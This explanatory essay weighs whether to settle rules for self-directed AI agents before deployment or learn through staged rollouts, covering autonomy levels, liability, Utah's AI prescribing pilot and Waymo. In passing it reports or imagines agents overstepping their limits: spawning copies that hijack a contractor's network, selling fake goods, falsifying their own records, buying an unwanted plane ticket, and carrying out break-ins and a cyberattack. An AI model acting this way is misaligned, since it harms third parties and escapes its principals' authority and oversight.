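# Living with self-directed AI systems: the frictions to expect and whether to settle the rules before deployment

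## What self-directed AI systems are and what questions they raise

A self-directed AI system, or AI agent, chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, while a chatbot answers a question about flights, an agent running on the same model compares the fares, picks a seat and pays, and tries another airline if the flight sells out first. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can also write code and read a screen) with tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a payment card. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

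AI agents now shop, write software, trade and answer customers in markets and institutions built for people. Some of the resulting frictions are already familiar, such as disputes over who pays for an agent's mistake. People also disagree about whether societies should settle the main rules before these systems become widespread, or let them spread and correct what goes wrong.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

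Definitions of an agent emphasise different features. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as anything that can sense its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal, which includes both a robot arm and a shopping program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers and engineers, defines an agent as something that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". This definition includes drones, agents created by other agents, and groups of agents working together. It suits questions of responsibility because people usually take ownership of an act when they approve it.

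Neither definition gives a sharp boundary, and there may not be one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) breaks agency into seven capacities, among them having goals, planning, learning from results and doing all this without outside control. A system can have more or less of each. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room scores low on most of them. A driverless taxi scores much higher, and it has to, because nobody would use one if they had to specify every turn.

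The most suitable scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). It measures autonomy by how far an agent's designers intend it to run without its user, and names each of five levels after the role left to that user. The paper illustrates the levels with a research report, but planning a holiday works just as well as an example. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes a traveller who prefers window seats, has a peanut allergy and likes hotels with a pool.

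At level 1 the traveller is an operator. She plans the trip, opens the airline's site and compares dates herself, while the agent suggests a search or summarises hotel reviews when she wants it to. At level 2 she is a collaborator. She and the agent draft the itinerary together and split the work. The agent looks for flights while she chooses the hotel, and she can edit its choices or take over the browser at any time.

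At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent draws up the itinerary and works through it, stopping to ask about things only she knows, such as whether she would accept a stopover for a cheaper fare. She can pause it and request changes, but she may no longer be able to take over the task herself. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent picks the flight, the hotel and the restaurants, and contacts her only when it needs a password, a signature on the payment or help with an obstacle it can't get past. At level 5 she is an observer. She names a destination and a budget and receives a booked holiday. Beyond that, she can only read the log or use an emergency off-switch.

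The word "self-directed" fits levels 3 to 5. A capable model does not have to operate at those levels, since a developer can require even the most powerful system to check with its user before every click. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, similarly distinguish autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right that someone grants, and argue that whoever grants the right implicitly accepts responsibility for the results. The law has not yet adopted this principle. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for whoever deploys an agent as an open question.

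A level describes how an agent is designed, but people don't always use a product as its designers meant. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve every request without checking it, in which case a level 4 agent would in practice operate as a level 5 agent. Level numbers also don't carry over from one scale to another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, lists an older scale on which the AI is the consultant and the human is in charge, almost the reverse of Feng's level 3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's scale to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

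### What agents do at the end of 2026

The usual measure of a model's ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

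The working-week figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long agents run unattended. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR's long-standing task set also consists mostly of software problems with checkable answers. Agents do worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The working-week figure is therefore best read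 as a measure of what agents can do on well-specified problems.

Public use of self-directed AI systems is still small. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2 per cent were agents browsing for a person. Packer's firm sells software for detecting agents, so it had an incentive to find a higher figure. On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, as Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, reported a hundredfold surge in agent traffic in Angelo (2026), *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*. That surge can be consistent with low overall use because agent traffic started from a very small base.

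### How agents differ from people and from older machines

People have long experience of absorbing newcomers, such as immigrants, apprentices and new firms. Unlike AI agents, human newcomers take years to train, work at roughly the same pace as everyone else and can be summoned to court in person.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up her internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and enlist a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents come to her door and tell her that her network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the AI agent that authorised the connection.

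The story is invented, but the conditions it describes are real. Starting another copy of an agent costs very little, and Arbel and colleagues cite a current model, Kimi K2.5, whose makers advertise swarms of up to 100 sub-agents. Those copies act quickly, while courts reconstruct events slowly, after the fact. There is also no obvious thing to arrest, because a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world, and the law doesn't recognize the agent as such. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a person has a birth certificate and a social security number, while an agent has neither and can't get ordinary financial services without a legal entity to sponsor it.

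Copies of an agent also share a model, so they tend to share its faults. According to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026), agents from Meta and OpenAI sent 89 per cent of the agent requests that the security firm HUMAN recorded in October 2026, and one product, Meta's Muse, sent 59 per cent. A thousand copies of Muse may well make the same mistake on the same afternoon, whereas a thousand human shoppers would make somewhat different ones.

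Finally, an agent depends on a developer who can alter or withdraw it. Gabriel and colleagues point out that this third party is always present in a person's dealings with an AI system. In 2023 the company behind the companion chatbot Replika changed the underlying model and blocked erotic role play. The update reportedly left many users devastated, and one compared it to a lobotomy. An employer can't alter a member of staff overnight, but a firm that runs its customer service on another company's agent is exposed to this kind of change.

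Few of these features are new on their own. Software has always been easy to copy, and companies have no bodies either. But a motion-sensitive light switch has a fixed set of responses, so whoever built or installed it has in effect chosen its actions in advance. An agent may take a harmful step that no human chose, foresaw or checked, and a thousand copies may take the same step before anyone checks it.

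### The coexistence questions

Coexistence questions concern the terms on which people and self-directed systems share markets, services, institutions and public life. Gillian Hadfield, an expert on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that nobody had yet built the infrastructure to fit agents into the rules that keep markets in order. Yang and Zhai list many puzzles, including whether agents could become citizens and whether a fleet of drones with one central decision-maker counts as one agent or many. Most of these issues fall under seven questions.

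| Question | What is at issue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for harm? | When an agent causes a loss, someone has to decide which person or firm pays. | An Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a discounted bereavement fare in 2022. A tribunal held the airline to it in 2024, as Gabriel and colleagues recount. |
| How do others identify an agent? | A victim, a shop or a regulator needs to know which agent acted, and for whom. | In the home-network story of Arbel and colleagues, nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection. |
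| May it own property and make contracts? | The law can let an agent hold money and bind itself, or treat every deal as its principal's. | An agent that earns fees can't bank them unless a legal entity sponsors it, on the account in *The Agent Economy*. |
| How may it use shared services? | Services with limited capacity need terms for users that never tire and can multiply. | Agents compete for scarce event tickets, to the cost of rival buyers, a case that Yang and Zhai raise. |
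| What happens to work and income? | If agents do what people now do for pay, the gains may go to different people. | Yang and Zhai wonder whether a worker could hand her duties to an agent and take leave. |
| Does it have any standing of its own? | People might owe something to the agent itself, apart from what they owe its owner. | Yang and Zhai suggest resetting the goals of agents built for crime instead of destroying them, partly on ethical grounds. |
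| Who may switch it off? | Users, developers and governments may each claim the right to stop an agent, or to keep it running. | In a Ted Chiang story that Gabriel and colleagues cite, a company drops support for childlike agents and their human carers scramble to save them. |

The answers to these questions depend on one another. A liability rule is little use to a victim who can't trace the agent. If an agent owns property, a court can seize it to compensate victims, but the agent's principal may also find it easier to shift blame onto the agent. Settling one question early can therefore narrow the choices on the rest.

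### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a difficulty that affects both the case for settling any of these questions early and the case against. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time its effects are plain, firms, habits and laws have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. This process, in which an arrangement becomes harder to change as more people come to depend on it, is called entrenchment.

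Agents illustrate the information half well. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which makes the measurements, predicted how long a software task the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours of human work. By early March the newest model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and she published a retraction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Even the 12-hour figure was uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A legislature drafting rules for the next decade has a harder job than a specialist whose forecast for a single benchmark looked outdated within two months, because it must also guess how people will use agents.

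Before OpenAI released its first web-browsing agent in 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that AI agents will gain economic value because they will be useful. By the time governments see the danger, he argued, agents may be too valuable for anyone to have the power to stop them. This is a prediction about politics, and how often early arrangements become difficult to change is a historical question.

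The Collingridge dilemma does not by itself favour early rules, though some readers have taken it as an argument for controlling technologies while they are still manageable. Collingridge himself advised keeping technologies flexible and decisions decentralised, and limiting the harm from mistakes, so that people could learn quickly and change course.

### What "before deployment" can still mean

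Agents are already on sale and in use, so it is too late to settle all the rules before deployment. But rules can still be settled before a particular step, such as releasing a new model, allowing a higher level of autonomy or using agents in a new field. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would work this way. An outside body would test an agent and cap the level of autonomy at which it may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Margaret Mitchell and co-authors argue for a ban on fully autonomous agents, which would also set a rule in advance, for the highest level of autonomy.

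How much time remains to set rules depends on the field. In online shopping, where agents account for one order in 6,150, a government could still write the rules before most buyers or sellers have adapted to agents. Inside companies, less time may remain than it seems. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they cite no survey. Anyone introducing a rule now would first have to find out which agents were already in use.

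The point of no return depends on how disruptive it would be to withdraw or change the system. That disruption can grow while the system still has few users, so counting users is a poor way to tell when the point has been reached. Replika's customers were a small share of the public in 2023, but many of them experienced one software update as a bereavement.

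## The case for settling the rules first

Advocates of early rules want societies to set the terms before people come to depend on AI agents, because that dependence makes the agents harder to change or withdraw. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offer the most detailed plan in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They describe markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and argue that people should design those markets before they form on their own.

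### Designed and accidental markets

Suppose two families want the same beach house for the same week, and each has an AI assistant to book it. One family cares most about the beach, while the other would be nearly as happy near a railway station. The assistants negotiate, and the second family's assistant gives up the house in return for a payment, which it can spend later on something its family wants more. If most households had such assistants, they would negotiate constantly, and much faster than anyone could follow.

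Somebody may design a market of this kind, or it may grow up by accident as people adopt agents. It may also be sealed off from the human economy or open to it, a property that Tomašev and colleagues call permeability. People lose money if an open market collapses, while the damage from a sealed market's collapse stays among the agents.

A market for AI agents can be designed or accidental, and sealed or open, in any combination. A test market in a laboratory is designed and sealed, while early proposals for agent markets were designed but open. An accidental market might end up partly sealed because agents and people find it awkward to pay each other. An accidental, open market forms when agents join the existing economy with no special arrangements. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading toward this last kind, because no single company or government controls how open the market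 is. For instance, a bank that refuses to deal with agents may lose customers to one that accepts them.

They want to control the points of contact between agents and the human economy rather than seal agents off completely, since a market with no connection to that economy would be useless. For example, agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision.

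Design could also make the market fairer. In early studies of negotiation between AI assistants, the more capable assistant tended to get its user the better deal, so in an accidental market the family with the better assistant would have an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. The result counts as fair if nobody would swap their purchases and unspent money for someone else's. With equal budgets, each family would have to decide how much the beach was worth to it. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this is only a partial remedy, because a more capable assistant can also bid more cleverly.

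Tomašev and colleagues want to settle the rules in advance mainly because an agent can make thousands of decisions before a human supervisor has read the first. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025). Nobody could build safeguards in the middle of a crash, so Tomašev and colleagues want them in place beforehand, with automated overseers to watch the agent market, a second automated layer to freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts to judge the hardest cases.

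Several of the same researchers later gave a more urgent reason to settle the rules first. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) may first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, rather than in a single system as most safety work assumes. Testing each agent separately could miss it. They therefore treat designed agent markets, sealed or partly sealed, as a safety measure as well as an economic one.

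### What agent markets lack

Human markets rely on legal arrangements so old that few people notice them. Hadfield and Koh trace some of them back to the 4th century BCE, when the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames so that it could tax people. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Today a company must register before it can sue or be sued. Strangers will do business with it partly because a court can find it if the deal goes wrong.

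Agents have no equivalent. The most obvious gap is identity, which agent IDs are usually proposed to fill, but an ID alone wouldn't settle who has to pay. Hadfield and Koh discuss an agent told simply to go and make $1 million. If it opened an online shop and sold fake handbags, its user could argue that she neither foresaw this nor could have prevented it, and the law rarely holds people liable in those circumstances. She could also argue that she never authorised it, since a principal normally answers only for acts within the authority she gave, or appeared to give. The instruction is too vague to establish where that authority ended, and the buyer of a handbag may have no one to sue.

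Agent markets also lack a settled way to keep records of past behaviour. Records help strangers cooperate because cheating makes it harder to do business later. But it's unclear how long they should last. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent for one accidental breach of contract, and long records can send all the business to a few established agents. An agent might also erase or falsify its own record, and in one model that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation among long-lived participants then always breaks down.

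Licensing is missing too. A government might require special training and testing before an agent practises law or helps to run a power grid, much as it does for doctors. To write those requirements, officials would need to know how the underlying models work, but trade secrecy makes that hard to learn. Although a regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, it can't afford to rebuild a leading AI model to see how its developer trained it.

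Hadfield and Koh mostly pose these as questions for other economists. Their chapter is good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that anyone knows how to fill it. The gap remained a year later, when Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop with AI companies and standards bodies, found many protocols in development but no working infrastructure to identify, track and control agents. They cite an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI, but attackers who covered their tracks might have been harder to find.

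### Which decisions can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Parliaments, courts and human brains would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, they imagine the past century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

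MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions have to be made before far more capable AI exists, though they accept that other hard questions can be left to it. If that AI shares human aims, it could answer those questions better than people can now, and if it doesn't, the answers won't matter much. For example, they see little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would put off most preparation for nanotechnology.

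Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a government, and would then control the more capable AI that followed. Waiting can also close off an option if somebody else sets a precedent first. Governments are now forming norms on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space agreement remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

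Other decisions can't wait because people and institutions need time. Countries take years to negotiate a treaty. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so voters or company boards may choose the people in charge at the critical moment long before it arrives.

Their most original argument concerns agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and one of them has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything. A guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and wealth would give that country the same share on average, but it would be worth more, because a country gains far more from its first fifth of the world's resources than from its last. If value rose with the square root of the share, for example, the guarantee would be worth about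 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Both countries could therefore gain by agreeing to share before the race is decided, since the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same thinking to agents by comparing them with the early internet. Technical protocols and laws from that period still shape the internet, including Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. In March 2025 they found that people had given very little thought to the equivalent rules for agents, such as whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its border.

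They put the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at better than even and think it could plausibly start in the next decade, but much of their advice doesn't depend on that forecast being right. They compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison works well for research, training and contingency plans, which cost little if the explosion never comes. It works less well for binding law, because a bad law does harm every year whether or not the explosion comes.

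### The premises of the argument

The case for early rules has four premises:

1. People can foresee some of the frictions that agents will cause.
2. An arrangement becomes more expensive to change as more people use it.
3. Lawmaking is slower than adoption.
4. The interests that would resist a rule are weaker early on.

If all four premises are true, governments should settle the foreseeable questions before agents become widespread. A weaker version of the argument can still hold if some of the premises are false.

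The case for settling the rules first depends on foresight. If nobody can tell what agents will do to a market, early rules are guesses, and governments should limit themselves to general preparation, such as finding out who is running which systems. There are some grounds for confidence that the effects can be predicted. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, as well as evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. It would be surprising if agents that set prices never kept them above the competitive level too.

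But everything economists know about economic institutions comes from studying one kind of participant, human beings, as *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) observes. The paper uses this observation to encourage new designs for institutions for artificial agents, though it also implies that the designers have very little evidence to work with. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes to get more by running matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Such experiments could show how agents exploit a rule before the public has to live under it, but they would show much less about how people respond.

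The case for settling the rules first assumes that problems with AI systems become harder to fix once the systems are in use. Otherwise, governments could wait, accept any harm in the meantime, and fix the problems just as easily later. But rules also become harder to change. Firms build products around a bad law, hire people to comply with it, and may end up defending it. The difficulty of making changes later is therefore a reason to worry about early mistakes as well as about waiting.

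The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of slow lawmaking. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, recounts that the EU introduced the bill in 2021, modelled on product safety law and aimed at particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators had to make major last-minute revisions to cover general-purpose models. The law was slow, but the EU had also started early, and its early text missed the most important development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that institutional inertia could delay new arrangements for agents as well. Legislators can't act as fast as companies adopt agents, so they can't wait for trouble and respond within weeks. That is a reason to settle the rules early, in addition to entrenched practice and growing opposition.

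The premise that interests are still weak is the hardest to accept today. Two companies, Meta and OpenAI, already account for most recorded agent traffic. Google staff wrote *Virtual Agent Economies*, though in a personal capacity, and Google makes one of the communication protocols the paper describes. The paper calls for open standards that would let any company's agents take part, which counts against a self-serving reading. But if powerful interests are present from the start, they can shape early rules to suit themselves, and acting early may protect the companies that are already ahead. Waiting would help only if rivals or voters gained influence in the meantime, and people may instead have less leverage later.

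### When settling early pays

A simple calculation shows how these premises trade off. It is an illustration that none of these authors proposes, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a government must decide who pays when a shopping agent buys something its user didn't want. It can make a rule now, which will be wrong with probability p. A wrong rule costs E, including the cost of replacing it. Or the government can wait until the right answer is clear. Waiting costs H in harm meanwhile, such as disputed bills, and K in undoing the contracts and habits that have grown up. The government should settle the question now when:

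pE < H + K

Say that p is 0.5 and that the costs, in millions of euros, are 40 for E, 10 for H and 25 for K. Settling now costs 20 on average (half of 40), while waiting costs 35, so the government should settle. If K is only 5, waiting costs 15 and the government should wait.

Better foresight lowers p. Slow lawmaking raises H because the harm lasts longer, and entrenched practice and strong opposition raise K. In the first example, even a rule with an 85 per cent chance of being wrong would be worth making, because its average loss would be 34, compared with 35 for waiting. That is hard to believe, and it depends on the loss from a wrong rule never exceeding 40. The table shows the results when E changes as well.

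| Situation | Settling now | Waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice is hard to undo (E = 40, K = 25) | 20 | 35 | Settling |
| Practice is easy to undo (E = 40, K = 5) | 20 | 15 | Waiting |
| Practice is hard to undo, and so is a wrong rule (E = 80, K = 25) | 40 | 35 | Waiting |
| Practice is easy to undo, and the rule soon expires (E = 15, K = 5) | 7.5 | 15 | Settling |

The calculation assumes that a late rule will be right, which understates the cost of waiting. If a late rule also has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, at a cost of 40, the expected cost of waiting rises by 8. With K at 5, the total is then 23, and settling first again has the lower cost. The calculation also leaves out a third option, a supervised trial, which could show whether a rule works before a government commits to it.

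Some rules have a low enough p that the rest hardly matters. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* suggests that an agent should not be allowed to do anything that would be illegal for its user. It is hard to imagine a legislature regretting that starting point, though it gives no guidance on matters the law doesn't cover. A rule on how long to keep an agent's record would be much riskier.

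### Provisional rules and lasting commitments

Most of the concrete proposals for settling the rules first are provisional. Permanent rules would be rash for a technology that changes every few months. Even Tomašev and colleagues, who warn of a "fleeting opportunity", recommend limited, gradual rollouts.

Hadfield goes furthest in this direction. She wants governments to build the means of making rules before they decide what most of the rules should be. In July 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested each model and what they knew of its risks, but they wouldn't have to meet any set standard. The register would initially cover models just beyond GPT-4, the largest available at the time, though the three expected that threshold to move. Because business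 customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, a government that discovered a serious danger could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

A register like this has a low E, because officials can change the form if it collects the wrong information. It also reduces p for later rules, because the government learns what companies are building. Its main weakness is that disclosure alone compensates nobody, so the buyer of the fake handbag would still need a liability rule.

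Rules can also be conditional. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions on claiming resources in space that would take effect only if, for instance, the space economy grew to 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A shopping rule could also have a threshold, starting only when agents place, say, one online order in twenty, far more than they do now. Legislators would agree on the rule while the stakes were small, and nobody would have to comply unless agents reached that share.

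Controls on agents' money show why it helps to be able to undo a rule. Hadfield and colleagues consider strictly limiting agents' access to payment systems to stop rogue agents from accumulating wealth. They warn that such limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where oversight is weaker and nobody can reverse a payment. A government that tried the limits for a year could drop them if agents moved to cryptocurrencies.

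Other decisions are much harder to take back. If the law let agents own property, people would soon lend to them, work for them and sign long contracts with them. A later legislature that repealed the law would hurt everyone who had relied on it. So it makes sense to ask of any proposal who would lose if the rule lapsed in two years. Governments can act early at little risk if almost nobody would lose, but they need much better evidence first if many people would. MacAskill and Moorhouse take a similar approach to rights for AI systems. They see a case for some legal rights, but think the most important work for now is research into which ones would be desirable.

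Their proposed agreement between the United States and China doesn't fit this approach. A temporary promise to share power would be worthless, because the winner would let it expire. The two countries would have to bind themselves before they knew who would win, and accept the risk of agreeing to the wrong terms.

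## The case for learning through staged deployment

A government that can't tell which rule is right can let a few agents work under close supervision and use the results to write the rule, instead of guessing or waiting. Supporters of staged deployment want this to be the normal way of introducing self-directed systems. Companies would release them in steps, and people would loosen their oversight only as good results came in.

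### OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. In 2019 the company held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. By 2025 it regarded that caution as excessive. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thought the way to make the next one safe was "to learn from the current system".

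Real use can reveal faults that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

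Experience also supplies details that a liability rule needs. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and she notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the firm running the agent could have required her approval, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to answer for every such loss. The choice depends partly on who can prevent these mistakes most cheaply, which is hard to know before people use agents to shop. The white paper therefore offers seven practices as a starting point, with a list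 of questions to answer before anyone makes them binding.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the policy at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on The New York Times, he argued that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. He also described recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents at several companies and in government systems as lessons. Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still favoured building smarter AI but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would also require safeguards before each step up. These limits and safeguards matter because lessons from one system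 may not apply to a much more capable one.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes the company's account of its history. He worked on GPT-2 and says OpenAI released it in steps and shared lessons at each one, making it an early case of iterative deployment. He also thinks the 2025 statement biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, each stage could follow the last by default, whereas stages protect people only if bad or missing results prevent the next one.

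The stages also have to last long enough to produce results. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 to add safety tests, then gave it first to a limited set of organisations. Ordinary paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to expose an obvious fault, but probably not one that takes time to appear. OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

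### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah makes each stage depend on the results of the previous one. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited programme in which selected firms test a product under relaxed rules. The office can waive a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates that field also approves.

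*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. The system assesses images of an adult's face and structured medical information, then chooses from a fixed list of skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the pilot's three stages differently.

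| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. | Two physicians independently approve every prescription. |
| 2 | The AI prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. This stage extends to 500 patients. | Physicians review decisions weekly. To get here, the AI must match physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no case it should have refused. |
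| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week. | Monthly audits cover at least 10 per cent of prescriptions. |

In both accounts, physicians check everything at first and only samples by the end. The state's version also requires a company to meet a standard before it can advance. A severe reaction sends the system back to full physician review. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 unless the office extends it.

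The office runs these pilots mainly to find out whether a rule needs changing and how. It has already changed the terms of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Doctronic could originally qualify for the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Most of those could have been for blood-pressure pills, which would have revealed little about how the system handled antidepressants. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and it has removed two drugs from the list.

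The results so far are modest. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had agreed with 97 per cent of the renewals. Doctors evidently disagree with one another, so agreement with a doctor is an imperfect measure of a good decision. After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

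Small stages also miss rare harms. Suppose an AI system seriously injures one patient in 1,000. There is a 90 per cent chance that it injures none of the first 100 patients, and a 61 per cent chance that it injures none of the first 500. Utah can tolerate that risk for acne because the wrong cream usually does mild, temporary harm. The office is sensibly less willing to test products whose mistakes would be severe or hard to undo, so trials provide the least evidence about the uses people worry about most.

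### Waymo's advance and retreat

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has much more experience. It runs in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had opened freeways to passengers in only five places: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

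Waymo also publishes its injury record. According to its own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune covered the analysis in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The problem had recurred despite a restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May.

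Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, while its cars kept running on city streets. It planned to continue freeway tests with trained specialists, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports, so in effect it went back a stage. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

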